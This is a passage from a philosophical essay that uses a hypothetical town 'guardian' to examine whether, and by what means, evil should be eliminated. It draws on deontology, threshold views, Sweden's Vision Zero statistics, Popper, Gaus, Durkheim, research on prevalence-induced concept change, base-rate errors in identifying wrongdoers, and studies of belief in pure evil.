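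Nagel thinks that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. The guardian may knock down a mugger because he is attacking someone. It must not hurt the mugger's small son to make the mugger stop, even if the boy would suffer less than the victim, because the boy has done nothing that makes hurting him an appropriate response.

### One killing to prevent five

Suppose five men in the town are each about to murder someone, and the guardian can prevent all five murders only by murdering a sixth person, who is innocent. Most people think the guardian should not do it. But if murder is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid the one murder that would lead to fewer murders. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, because deontological theories forbid certain acts even when those acts would have better results. Hurley (2013) notes in *Paradox of Deontology*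 that the same puzzle arises for lying and injuring.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how concern that people not violate a rule can lead someone to refuse to violate it when violating it would prevent more extensive violations of the same rule. Samuel Scheffler asked in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) how it could be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would minimise the number of equally objectionable acts, and he did not find a satisfactory answer. A rule-follower cannot answer this objection by saying that murder is worse than any other kind of death, because the choice is between one murder and five.

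Nozick argued that rights limit what we may do and are not goals for us to maximise. In his view, there are only separate people with their own lives, and someone who is sacrificed for others gets nothing in return.

Some philosophers deny that wrongs to different people add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out that if harms to different people don't add up either, five deaths are no worse than one. Someone who could turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one would then have no reason to do so.

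Another answer is that each agent has a special responsibility for its own acts. Neither the five men nor the guardian may murder, but the guardian's duty concerns only the murder it would commit itself. This removes the apparent contradiction, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find the emphasis on one's own record narcissistic.

Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, instead defends the rule by appealing to the status of the possible victims. On her account, a person's status depends on what others may do to him, not on what actually happens to him. If the guardian may murder the sixth person, then anyone in the town, including the five, may be killed when that would prevent enough other murders. If it may not, everyone is more nearly inviolable. The five murderers would wrong their victims terribly, but they would not lower anyone's status, because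 murdering anyone would still be impermissible. Refusing to kill the sixth person therefore respects a status that the five share.

Shelly Kagan objected that status might also include what others may do to save a person. If the guardian may kill one to save five, people are less inviolable but more "saveable", and Kamm has to explain why inviolability matters more. The objection is especially strong for someone who does not know which of the six he will be, since he has a five in six chance of being killed if the guardian refuses to kill and a one in six chance if it agrees.

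*Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) is one defence of Kamm's approach. Defenders can reply that inviolability gives each person authority over his own life, whereas being saveable in this way would give him a claim on somebody else's. But murder completely ends a person's authority over his life, so it is still unclear why an agent who values that authority should not protect as much of it as possible. Saying that it would be good for people to be inviolable also does not show that they are. Kamm's account makes the rule coherent, which is what the paradox had put in doubt, but someone who is not drawn to inviolability could reject it without contradiction.

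### Newman's farthing

An absolutist might try to support the rule by claiming that wrongdoing is worse than any harm it could prevent. John Henry Newman, a Catholic convert and former Anglican priest, made an extreme claim of this kind in an 1850 lecture, reproduced in Newman Reader's *The Social State of Catholic Countries*. He said the Church would think it better for the earth to fail, and for all its millions of people to starve to death in agony, than for one soul to commit a single venial sin, which is a sin too slight to cut the sinner off from God. His examples were a deliberate lie that harms nobody and the theft of one farthing "without excuse".

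Mills (2020), in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven*, calls this one of Newman's most notorious lines and wishes it were untrue. Newman was answering the complaint that Catholic countries were backward, and wanted to show that the Church does not measure success by railways and drains. He also limited his claim to "temporal affliction", or suffering in this life. Someone who believes that souls are immortal and that sin offends God has some reason to accept the ranking, but without those beliefs it is very hard to see why a small lie should matter more than a famine.

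Newman also called this world and the soul "simply incommensurate". He probably meant that the soul always comes first, much as Ross put virtue above any amount of pleasure. If he meant that they cannot be compared at all, he could not say that the famine was better than the sin.

The ranking would not allow anyone to starve the world to prevent a lie, because deliberately starving people is a far graver sin than lying. But it seems to require an agent to refuse to lie even to save everyone from a natural famine, unless saving them excuses the lie or stops it from being a sin.

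But the ranking alone does not imply that an agent should never lie. Suppose a murderer asks the guardian which way his intended victim went. A lie would be a venial sin, while the murder would be a much worse one, committed by someone else. A guardian that wanted only to minimize sin would lie. Newman's ranking would rule out the lie only if combined with absolutism about means.

A guardian that only minimised sin would also reach terrible conclusions. Some people lie when they buy and sell, so the guardian would have reason to close the market even if this left many people poor. Like a strict negative utilitarian, it would prefer an empty town to an inhabited one. Newman could reject this preference because he thought the Church's purpose was to save souls, and there are none to save in an empty town.

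He did not propose to eliminate venial sin by force either. In the same lecture, he said that the Church has no warrant to enforce on people in general any virtues beyond those they need to avoid being separated from God, and that it might lose everything if it attempted more. So someone can believe that the smallest sin is worse than any earthly suffering and still settle for reducing sin in practice.

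### Whether refusing the lesser evil is self-indulgent

Suppose a gang has locked five people in a barn and will burn it down unless the guardian hangs the town's baker, who has done nothing wrong. If the guardian refuses, the families of the five may accuse it of caring more about its own innocence than about their relatives' lives.

The American philosopher Thomas Hill discusses choices of this kind in his 1983 essay *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil*. He observes that if everyone were fully conscientious, people might still face dilemmas because of natural disasters, but nobody would have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. These choices arise because other people are prepared to do terrible things. Garcia Gibson adopts Hill's terms in *Two views on political lesser evil*, calling the view that we may never do the lesser evil "purism" and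 the opposing view "pragmatism".

Nagel thinks the charge of self-indulgence is confused. Hanging the baker could make the guardian impure only if there were already something wrong with hanging him, so a wish for purity cannot be the basic reason against it. He adds that every moral theory tells people to do what is right, and therefore what keeps them morally pure, so a utilitarian who hangs the baker also thinks he is preserving his integrity.

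This answers the charge against the theory, but a particular purist may still be self-indulgent. One test is how the guardian would react if a deputy offered to hang the baker for it. If it felt relieved, it was probably worried about its own moral purity, but if it tried to stop the deputy, it was concerned for the baker.

The charge of selfishness is also weak when refusing harms nobody. Heyrick told her readers that even if their sugar boycott failed, they would at least have clean hands. Wanting to stop paying for slavery was not selfish, because they were giving up a luxury and no slave was worse off as a result.

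Garcia Gibson argues that doing the lesser evil is always permissible in politics, and sometimes required, even if purist restrictions apply to most other parts of life. The guardian resembles a politician because it acts for a whole town, and its office may give it a stronger duty to rescue the five than a passer-by would have. But the baker belongs to the same town, and he could say that the office also gives the guardian a stronger duty to protect him and no special right to hang him.

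### How much has to be at stake

If the gang threatened a million people instead of five, many who would have spared the baker would hesitate. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish, and strict absolutists agree. Anscombe thought that anyone who seriously considered having an innocent person executed to avoid a disaster showed a corrupt mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her remark as a peculiar, impatient restatement of absolutism, and the remark does leave the question unanswered. Nagel defends absolutism but thinks it may become impossible to keep to the rule when the case for breaking it is overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain.

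Threshold deontologists hold that moral constraints apply until enough is at stake, and then no longer apply. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the guardian may not kill one innocent person to save two, or even 900, but may do so to save 1,000. On a sliding version, the threshold depends on how serious the forbidden act is, so the guardian could lie when much less is at stake than would justify torture.

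The standard objection is that any such number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. Part of this objection is easy to answer, because many boundaries are vague, as we saw with the length of Blodgett's sentence. Someone can know that five lives are too few and a million are enough without knowing where the line falls.

Larry Alexander raised a harder problem. Suppose that 999 people are in danger and the guardian may kill an innocent person only if 1,000 lives are at stake. It could push one more person into danger, kill the innocent person and save all 1,000. One person would die instead of 999, but it is absurd that endangering somebody makes killing permissible. Threshold deontologists could refuse to count anyone the guardian endangers in order to reach the threshold. That seems sensible, but it adds another rule that needs explaining.

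It is also unclear how the guardian should reason above the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger, and it can save 998 without doing anything wrong but can save the last two only by killing someone. If the constraint no longer applies at all, the guardian may kill one person to save two, which was forbidden when only two were in danger. It seems better to ask what each killing would achieve. But if a killing counts as heavily as 1,000 deaths, the view starts to look like consequentialism with extra weight on the agent's own wrongs.

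None of this shows that strict absolutism is more plausible. A vague threshold is awkward, but strict absolutism would have an agent let a million people die rather than kill one. The more practical danger is that agents will claim to have reached the threshold when they have not. Heyrick noted that planters predicted massacres if Parliament freed the slaves, and had also predicted them about forty years earlier, when it considered letting more air into the holds of slave ships. Nagel's demand for extreme certainty helps guard against people who profit from an exception.

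A threshold deontologist can justify much less to eliminate the last few wrongs than to stop a massacre. If the town has two murders a year, saving those two people is nowhere near enough to permit killing an innocent person. But a guardian might argue that a single purge would end murder forever and prevent 1,000 murders over the next 500 years. The threshold deontologist could block this argument by counting only people in danger now, or by insisting on Nagel's certainty, which nobody could have about the next 500 years.

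### What an absolutist guardian may do

A guardian that accepts absolutism about both ends and means can aim to rid a town of murder, but only by permitted means. It can jam weapons, light the streets, arrest attackers, persuade people and refuse to trade with slaveholders. It may cause harm as a side effect, such as frightening a thief's family by breaking down his door, if the harm is not out of proportion to the good. If the only known way to prevent the last murder is to hang the baker, the guardian must keep looking for another way and let the murder happen if it finds none.

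This is consistent with never compromising if "never compromise" means never making peace with murder, because the guardian has not agreed to the murder or promised to leave future murderers alone. But if it means removing the evil by whatever means are necessary, the guardian cannot obey both kinds of absolutism in the baker's case.

The more acts an absolutist rules out, the more wrongs by other people they must be prepared to leave in place. If the guardian ruled out only the deliberate killing and torture of innocent people, it would still have nearly all of its ordinary methods. If it ruled out every lie, it could not send undercover officers into a gang or mislead a murderer about where his victim was hiding. If it ruled out all force, it could not even hold a mugger's arm.

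## Whether to aim at zero when zero may be out of reach

A guardian that refuses to hang the baker may never get the town's murders down to zero. It could still aim at zero, but whether it should is a separate question from whether a town without murder would be best. People sometimes get closer to what they want by aiming at something else, as an archer does when she aims above a distant target in order to hit it.

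Suppose one guardian aims for ten thefts a year and relaxes when it gets there, while another aims for none, keeps looking for open windows, and ends the year with six. The second guardian misses its target, but its town has fewer thefts. Aiming at zero can backfire, though. A guardian might spend its whole budget on a wall that stops thieves only when it is complete, run out of money before finishing it, and end up with a hundred thefts.

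In *Precis of Utopophobia*, the philosopher David Estlund (2020) argues that a theory of justice may be true even if no society will ever meet its standard. He does not claim that anyone should aim at that standard, and he adds that his argument is not a defence of practical proposals.

### What makes a goal rational

Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, ask what properties a goal needs if setting it is to help people achieve it. They name four, which we can apply to the guardian:

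- Precise: the guardian knows what would count as reaching the goal. "No murders" is precise, but "a nicer town" is not.
- Evaluable: it can find out how close it has come.
- Approachable: it can get closer.
- Motivating: the goal makes it, and the people it works with, want to act.

Goals can meet each criterion to different degrees, and some help mainly by guiding action while others help mainly by motivating it. The criteria require only that people can approach the goal, not that they can reach it, so a goal of zero murders may be rational even if preventing every murder is impossible.

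Zero wrongdoing does much worse on these criteria than zero murders. Nobody can count the fibs told in a town, and people disagree about which of them are wrong, so the guardian could reduce lying without being able to tell that it had.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

The Swedish parliament adopted the best-known goal of this kind, Vision Zero, in October 1997. Its long-term aim is that nobody should die or be seriously injured on Sweden's roads. The goal allows for accidents, because the planners assume that drivers will always make mistakes, and they try to build roads on which those mistakes aren't fatal. They put cable barriers between opposing lanes and replace crossroads with roundabouts, where cars may still collide but seldom at a deadly speed.

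Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, or about 61 per million inhabitants. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* gives a preliminary rate for 2025 of 20 per million, the lowest in the EU, which works out at a little over 200 deaths. The Swedish parliament's first interim target was at most 270 deaths in 2007, but there were 471. The next target was at most 220 in 2020. There were 204 deaths that year, when the pandemic kept many people at home. The number has hardly fallen since, although the government wants no more than 133 deaths in 2030.

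It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to aiming at zero. Great Britain had no national goal of zero, but it cut road deaths by about half between 1997 and 2013, as Sweden did. Barriers and slower traffic save lives whatever planners are aiming for. At most, the goal of zero may have made the Swedes more willing to pay for barriers and accept slower traffic.

Vision Zero does fairly well on precision, because its interim targets set the dates that the long-term goal lacks. It also does well on evaluation, because the authorities count deaths carefully. They have left suicides out of the official count since 2010, though, which makes the fall look slightly larger. But evaluation gets harder as the numbers get smaller. Norway has pursued a similar vision since 2001, and MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026) reports that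 road deaths there rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025. A country that averages 100 deaths a year will often have 90 or 110 by chance, so this rise may be partly bad luck.

The EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries by 2030 and to eliminate road deaths by 2050. According to POLIS's *EU road deaths decline in 2025, but progress remains slow* (2026), about 19,400 people died in 2025, 3 per cent fewer than the year before. If deaths keep falling by 3 per cent a year, about 9,000 people will still die in 2050.

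### Four objections to utopian goals

*Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) cautiously defends utopian or semi-utopian goals, with Vision Zero as an example, against the objections that they are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide it, counterproductive, and morally wrong to set.

A goal of no road deaths avoids the vagueness of a goal such as "a harmonious society". Even if no available measure will get planners to zero, they can still choose between measures by asking which gets them closer. Aiming for zero may also change which measures they consider. Someone who wants 10 per cent fewer deaths might put up more warning signs, while someone who wants none has to ask how to stop head-on collisions altogether.

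A goal is counterproductive if people give up after repeatedly missing it. Sweden missed its 2007 target by 201 deaths and did not give up, but one country's persistence is weak evidence. Interim targets probably help because they give people something they can reach.

The moral objection is strongest when politicians promise zero without expecting to deliver it. They may mislead the public or get credit for ambition without paying for any barriers. They could avoid this by saying openly that they are working toward zero but not predicting they will reach it. *Cautious utopias*, an article on long-term environmental goals, proposes something similar. A "cautiously utopian" goal is one that people believe they can achieve, though they aren't certain, and are willing to adjust if circumstances or their desires change.

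Other critics of Vision Zero complain that it gives too much weight to one good. In 1999 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued that trying to eliminate road deaths could cost so much that more people would die of other causes. Drivers also complain that lower speed limits restrict them for their own good, although speeding endangers other people as well.

Supporters sometimes reply that zero is the only target a decent government could set, since any other number means accepting that many deaths. But a minister who plans for 133 deaths in 2030 need not be content with them, just as a guardian that only reduces an evil need not tolerate the rest. So Elvik's criticism, which denies only that preventing deaths should come before everything else, is compatible with wanting every death prevented.

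### Popper's piecemeal reform

Popper had a more general objection to pursuing perfection. In *The Open Society*, he distinguishes two ways of reforming a society. The utopian engineer first decides what the ideal society would be like and then rebuilds the existing one to match. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst and most urgent evils and changes one institution at a time to deal with them.

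Popper's main argument for piecemeal reform is that it lets people learn from their mistakes. If a town introduces street lamps and thefts go up, people can see that the lamps were a bad idea and take them down. If it replaces its courts, schools and markets all in one year and thefts go up, nobody can tell which change was to blame. Rebuilding everything also causes so much inconvenience that the authorities will have to ignore many complaints and will struggle to pick out the reasonable ones. And since the work takes longer than one lifetime, the next generation may not want the society that people suffered to build.

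This is a good argument against designing a perfect town, but not against aiming for no murders. In "Utopia and Violence", a 1947 lecture, Popper himself recommended working for "the elimination of concrete evils". A guardian can try to eliminate murder in small steps and check the effect of each one. But a guardian that wants to end all wrongdoing looks like a utopian engineer, because it would have to change families, friendships and trade all at once.

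Piecemeal reform can also fail, because some evils depend on several institutions that support one another, and changing only one may make no difference or make things worse. Suppose the town's judges take bribes because their salaries are too small to live on. Punishing bribery without raising their pay might leave the town without judges.

### Gaus and the valley on the way

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus examined this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured possible societies as points on a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. On a smooth landscape with one peak, a reformer doesn't need to know where the peak is, because going uphill always leads there. An ideal is a useful guide only when the landscape is rugged, because the nearest peak may not be the highest. But on a rugged landscape, reaching the highest peak may require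 making society less just first.

In this example, everyone in the town carries a weapon and the night watch is badly run. Each year the guardian can move the town one row up or down the table, and it can keep the town at any row it reaches. The numbers are invented.

| State of the town | Serious wrongs a year |
|---|---|
| Everyone armed, good watch | 30 |
| Everyone armed, poor watch (now) | 40 |
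| A quarter of residents disarmed | 50 |
| Half disarmed | 70 |
| Three quarters disarmed | 55 |
| Nobody armed | 0 |

Within a year, improving the watch reduces the town's wrongs to 30 annually, and a guardian that accepts only improvements will stay there. To reach zero, it has to disarm people gradually, and honest residents give up their weapons before the robbers do. The town then suffers 50, 70 and 55 wrongs in the first three years and none after that. Those 175 wrongs compare with 90 over the same three years under the improved watch. Disarmament has the lower total from the sixth year, when the total under the watch reaches 180.

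So far this favours the ideal, if the guardian is patient and the table is right. Gaus's main point is that the table may well be wrong. We know a fair amount about societies similar to our own and much less about very different ones, and nobody in the town has ever lived without weapons. Suppose the guardian thinks that disarmament might instead leave the town permanently at 60 wrongs a year, because people would start fighting with kitchen knives. Over 20 years, the improved watch would mean 600 wrongs. Disarmament would mean 175 in the first three years and then either none or 60 a year for 17 years. For disarmament to do better on average, the guardian would have to be more than about 58 per cent confident that it will reduce wrongs to zero.

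Gaus calls the dilemma reformers face between local improvements they can be fairly sure of and an ideal they understand only vaguely "the Choice". If they always put the ideal first, people go on suffering injustices that somebody knew how to fix, which is why he thinks an ideal can become tyrannical.

His argument depends on having to pass through the intermediate states. If the guardian could make every weapon vanish overnight, it would avoid the worse states in between, though it would still be unsure what a world without weapons would be like. Antigua did something like this when it skipped apprenticeship. The argument also matters less for evils where each step helps. On Swedish roads, most new barriers save a few lives, so planners rarely have to give up a sure improvement to pursue zero.

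### Durkheim's society of saints

So far we have assumed that what counts as evil stays the same while the guardian works to eliminate it. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim denied this in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). He asked readers to imagine a society of saints, a perfect monastery. It would have no murders or thefts, but faults that seem trivial elsewhere would cause as much scandal there as ordinary crimes do outside.

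Durkheim thought of a crime as an act that offends strong feelings shared by most people in a society. Theft and petty unfairness in a bargain both offend respect for other people's property. Most people feel this respect strongly enough to punish thieves, but they only disapprove of unfair traders. For theft to disappear, everyone, including those who now steal, would have to feel the respect more strongly. But then they would find unfair traders intolerable too, and would start to treat them as criminals.

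Durkheim concluded that crime is a normal and even useful part of any society. If shared feelings were so strong that nobody offended them, they would also be too strong to change. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and Durkheim thought his crime, independence of thought, helped prepare a morality the Athenians needed. This is an argument for letting people break with the morality of their time. It doesn't give the guardian any reason to permit murder, because a town can let people question its beliefs without letting them kill each other.

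Durkheim's explanation also assumes that crime falls because people's feelings become stronger. A guardian that jams weapons could eliminate murder without changing anyone's feelings, so his mechanism would not start. But psychologists have found a different mechanism, which requires only a change in how often people encounter something.

### Blue dots and unethical proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues began by showing 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots each, one at a time, on a range from very purple to very blue, and asking whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots and then fell in stages to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called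 not blue.

The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students only reduced it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

The researchers then showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for experiments. In one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and students in that group became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. A typical ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy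 for itching.

Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning agents may therefore "fail to recognize the success of their own efforts". Suppose, for example, that a shove is the thirty-first worst wrong people in the town commit in a year. If the guardian prevents the thirty worst, the shove becomes the worst wrong of the year, although it hurts no more than before.

The effect appeared mostly in borderline cases. The students did not begin to call very purple dots blue, so the experiments don't show that a peaceful town would end up treating everything as wicked. Each experiment also lasted one session, whereas moral standards change over decades, and for many other reasons.

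### Whether the finding holds up

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect for colours, but they have also found conditions under which it weakens or reverses. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) gave the dot and research-proposal tasks to 60 younger adults and 60 people aged 60 or over. The older group was less affected in both tasks. They explain this partly with a model by Robert Wilson, in which people contrast each case with the ones they have just seen but also tend to repeat their recent answers. This repetition counteracts the widening, and older people repeated their answers more.

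Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found a more important limit. Their 51 participants judged whether dots were blue, sometimes with feedback after each answer and sometimes without. As blue dots became rare, participants widened the category when they got no feedback, but when they did get it they narrowed the category and began to miss dots that counted as blue. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had just had feedback did not widen the category once the feedback stopped.

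So a town may make either mistake. Baggage screeners seldom see weapons and are known to overlook some of them, and people who seldom meet cruelty might also fail to notice it. Feedback would be harder to give about morals than about dots, because nobody has a list of the correct answers. But a town could get some of the benefit of feedback by defining its crimes in writing and having courts tell people when they have accused someone of something that isn't a crime.

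Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is equally general in social judgements. They note that researchers found it when people judged the size of women's bodies but not of men's. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which checks published psychology experiments, failed to replicate the result about women's bodies with 201 participants. It warned that this is weak evidence against the effect, because participants saw very few of the borderline images where the effect was most likely to appear.

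Albrecht and Spektor also describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the remaining examples of the rare category became more extreme. This fits the idea that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen. It suggests that a town could keep its standards steadier by remembering what real atrocities were like, though nobody seems to have tested this.

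The ethics result, which matters most for the guardian, has had less independent testing than the colour result, because Levari also co-wrote the study of older adults. In 2026 FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page proposing studies for replication, still carried a call for collaborators to repeat the original work.

### When the line moves

If people widen their idea of evil as evil declines, a guardian that aims to remove whatever they call evil may never finish. Whether this counts against the aim depends on why people widen their idea of evil.

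People who count more things as wrong when serious wrongs become rarer are sometimes making a mistake. Levari and colleagues say that a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. But sometimes the standard hasn't changed and people have only moved on to the next problem. Big Think reports Gilbert's example of emergency-room staff, who reasonably give a lesser injury prompt attention when nobody worse is waiting. In other cases, people come to see a wrong that was there all along. English courts did not recognise until 1991 that a man could be guilty of raping his wife, and that change was an improvement even though it made more acts count as crimes.

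In all of these cases, the original evil may still be gone. Suppose a town once had 100 murders a year and now has none, but treats 100 insults a year as serious crimes. If a murder does 1,000 units of harm and an insult does 1, the harm has fallen from 100,000 units to 100, even though the number of "crimes" is the same. Zero murders is a fixed target as long as the guardian doesn't change what it means by murder. The broader definition of serious crime reflects the town's success and is no reason to have left the murders in place.

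A guardian becomes dangerous if it keeps the same methods while its targets change. One that was right to break down doors to stop murders may keep breaking them down to stop insults, because insults are now the worst wrongs it can find. It should therefore decide how much force each wrong deserves by the harm it does, not by its rank among the wrongs that remain.

### Bradley on the end of morality

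The British philosopher F. H. Bradley thought that the aim of eliminating evil is contradictory even if the standard for what counts as evil never changes. In *Ethical Studies* (1876), he argued that morality consists in trying to make ourselves what we ought to be, so it requires a bad self to overcome. "Where there is no imperfection there is no ought", he wrote, and without an ought there is no morality. He concluded that morality contradicts itself, because it requires us to remove all our imperfection, which we can never do and which would abolish morality if we did. He thought that this contradiction leads us beyond morality to religion.

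The guardian shouldn't worry that an aim is contradictory because achieving it would make it unnecessary. A doctor who cured everyone for good would have nothing left to do, but she wouldn't have undermined medicine, because the point of medicine is health. Bradley's argument would be a reason to stop short of eliminating evil only if the struggle to be good were worth more than being good, which would be a strange view because the point of the struggle is to be good.

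Goodness also probably would not end when the struggle did. Kant held that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, because such a will follows the moral law of its own accord. If he is right, a perfect agent would need no commands or reproaches but would still treat people fairly and kindly.

The other half of Bradley's contradiction, that we ought to achieve what we never can, is a problem only if "ought" means that we must fully reach the goal. A person who will never be perfectly honest can still tell fewer lies this year than last. In Edvardsson and Hansson's terms, perfect honesty is approachable even if unattainable.

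Bradley was writing about removing all imperfection from the self. A town with no murders, or even no crimes, would still be full of people who were sometimes lazy, vain or unkind and ought to do better.

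## Who may judge others wicked and act on the judgement

Before the guardian can act against wicked people, someone has to decide who they are. A well-meaning guardian may be the wrong one to decide, for three reasons. It may be mistaken about who is wicked. It may lack standing, the moral entitlement to blame or correct a particular person for a particular wrong. Or it may lack jurisdiction, meaning authority over the people it wants to judge.

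An agent can have one of these problems without the others. A judge who takes bribes may be right that a defendant took one too, and she may have the authority to sentence him, but he can reasonably resent a lecture from her. A French policeman on holiday in Madrid may correctly recognise a thief and have a spotless record, but he has no authority to imprison the thief.

### When most of the suspects are innocent

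Suppose that 10,000 people live in the town and 100 of them are wicked, meaning they will do something terrible if they get the chance. The guardian gives everybody a test that is right 95 per cent of the time for both wicked and innocent people. The test flags 95 of the 100 wicked people. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 innocent people, which is 495. So 84 per cent of the 590 people it flags are innocent.

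The town has 99 times as many innocent people as wicked ones, so a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent will flag more innocent people than there are wicked people in the town. This is surprising because a 5 per cent error rate sounds as if it means that only about 5 per cent of the people flagged are innocent.

A guardian that banished everyone the test flagged would ruin 495 innocent people and leave five wicked ones in the town. If it only spoke privately to each person flagged, the mistakes might be tolerable. The accuracy required therefore depends on what the guardian plans to do with the results. To ensure that no more than one in a hundred of the people banished was innocent, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 innocent people.

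The problem also gets worse as the guardian succeeds. The table shows the results the same test would give in the same town with different numbers of wicked people.

| Wicked people in the town | Wicked people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 499.95 | 99.8% |

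The guardian would have to accuse about 500 innocent people to find the last wicked person. This is a reason not to aim for a town with no wicked people, even if testing required no resources.

A second test would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag about 90 of the 95 wicked suspects and 25 of the 495 innocent ones. Only 22 per cent of the people who failed both tests would be innocent. A third such test would bring this below 2 per cent, though about 14 wicked people would have escaped by then. But the guardian can't get independent errors by repeating the same test. If a man fails because his shyness looks like guilt, he will fail every time. The guardian needs a different kind of evidence, such as a witness who saw the suspect somewhere else.

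### The wheat and the tares

An old Christian argument for leaving the wicked alone is partly about mistakes of this kind. In the Gospel of Matthew (13:24–43), a farmer sows wheat, and an enemy comes at night and sows tares among it. The tares were probably darnel, a weed that looks very like wheat until the ears form. The farmer's servants offer to pull up the tares, but he refuses because they might pull up wheat too. He tells them to let both grow until the harvest, when the reapers will burn the tares. Jesus explains that the field is the world, the tares are the wicked, and the reapers are angels who will come at the end of the age.

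The farmer sees no good in the tares and fully expects to get rid of them, but he objects to the servants doing it now. They might mistake young wheat for tares, which is the same problem the guardian has with its 495 innocent suspects. Even when they recognise a tare, pulling it up may uproot the wheat tangled in its roots. Similarly, even if the guardian were right that a man was violent, banishing him would harm the three children his wages fed, and a better test would not prevent that.

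People also differ from weeds in that they can change. Augustine observed that someone who is a weed today may be wheat tomorrow. A guardian that waits may therefore find fewer wicked people when it acts.

Readers have disagreed about how much patience the farmer recommended. John Chrysostom, a fourth-century preacher who became archbishop of Constantinople, took the parable to forbid killing heretics but not silencing them. Aquinas thought that, since the farmer was worried about the wheat, the authorities could execute heretics whenever this would not endanger good people. Roger Williams, who founded the colony of Rhode Island, argued against all religious persecution in 1644. He pointed out that the field is the world and not the Church, so the tares in it must include the false believers whom governments were punishing. He still thought governments should punish murderers and thieves.

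The guardian needs an exception like Williams's. The farmer loses little by waiting, since the harvest is only a few months away and his reapers will make no mistakes. The guardian has no infallible reapers to wait for, and a man it leaves alone may kill someone next week. The parable gives it a good reason not to uproot people it merely suspects, but a much weaker reason to stand by while they attack somebody.

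### Belief in pure evil

A judge's expectations about what wicked people are like affect how often the judge is mistaken. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister calls one common picture of them the "myth of pure evil". *Angels and Demons Are Among Us* (Webster and Saucier, 2013) lists its eight parts. In this picture, evildoers hurt people deliberately and for pleasure, and their victims are wholly innocent. They come from outside the community and hate its peace and order. They are conceited, they cannot control their rage, and they will never change.

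Most people who do terrible things do not regard their actions as evil, as Baumeister (2020) points out in *Human Evil*, and some are idealists who believe they are doing good. He finds idealism in some ways the most disturbing cause of evil. A guardian that looked only for gloating sadists would overlook idealists, including itself.

Webster and Saucier wanted to know whether people who believe in pure evil also favour harsher treatment of wrongdoers. They wrote a 22-item questionnaire and gave it to several groups of American students, who rated each statement from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 7 (agree very strongly). One statement was that society could become more peaceful "by simply wiping out all the evildoers". Another was that there is no point in trying to reform evil people. Each group's average score was between 3.6 and 4.1, close to the middle of the scale.

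In the first two groups, belief in pure evil correlated positively with support for the death penalty (0.32 and 0.31) and negatively with support for rehabilitating criminals (−0.27 and −0.21). (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) In a later group of 132 students, the belief correlated with support for torture (0.25) and for extreme or preemptive military force (0.42). These relationships are moderate. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in one attitude statistically account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in the other. The belief had almost no correlation with support for diplomacy (−0.05), so believers seemed to want more force without wanting less diplomacy.

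All these students attended one Midwestern university less than 20 miles from a large military base, so they may not be typical even of American students. But *Stigmatizing 'evildoers'* (2024) surveyed a broader group of 1,162 American adults and found a similar pattern. Those who believed in evil forces tended to support more punitive policies, as did those who believed in redemptive violence, the idea that good must defeat evil by force. Only the belief in redemptive violence was associated with less support for rehabilitation, so someone can apparently believe in evil and still want to help criminals reform.

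It is more worrying for the guardian that people who believe in pure evil may ignore evidence about the individual they are judging. In *Demons are everywhere* (2015), participants recommended harsher punishment for a criminal who fitted the stereotype of evil than for one who did not. But those who believed strongly in pure evil recommended harsher punishment whichever criminal they read about, and their belief predicted the punishment better than the criminal's traits did.

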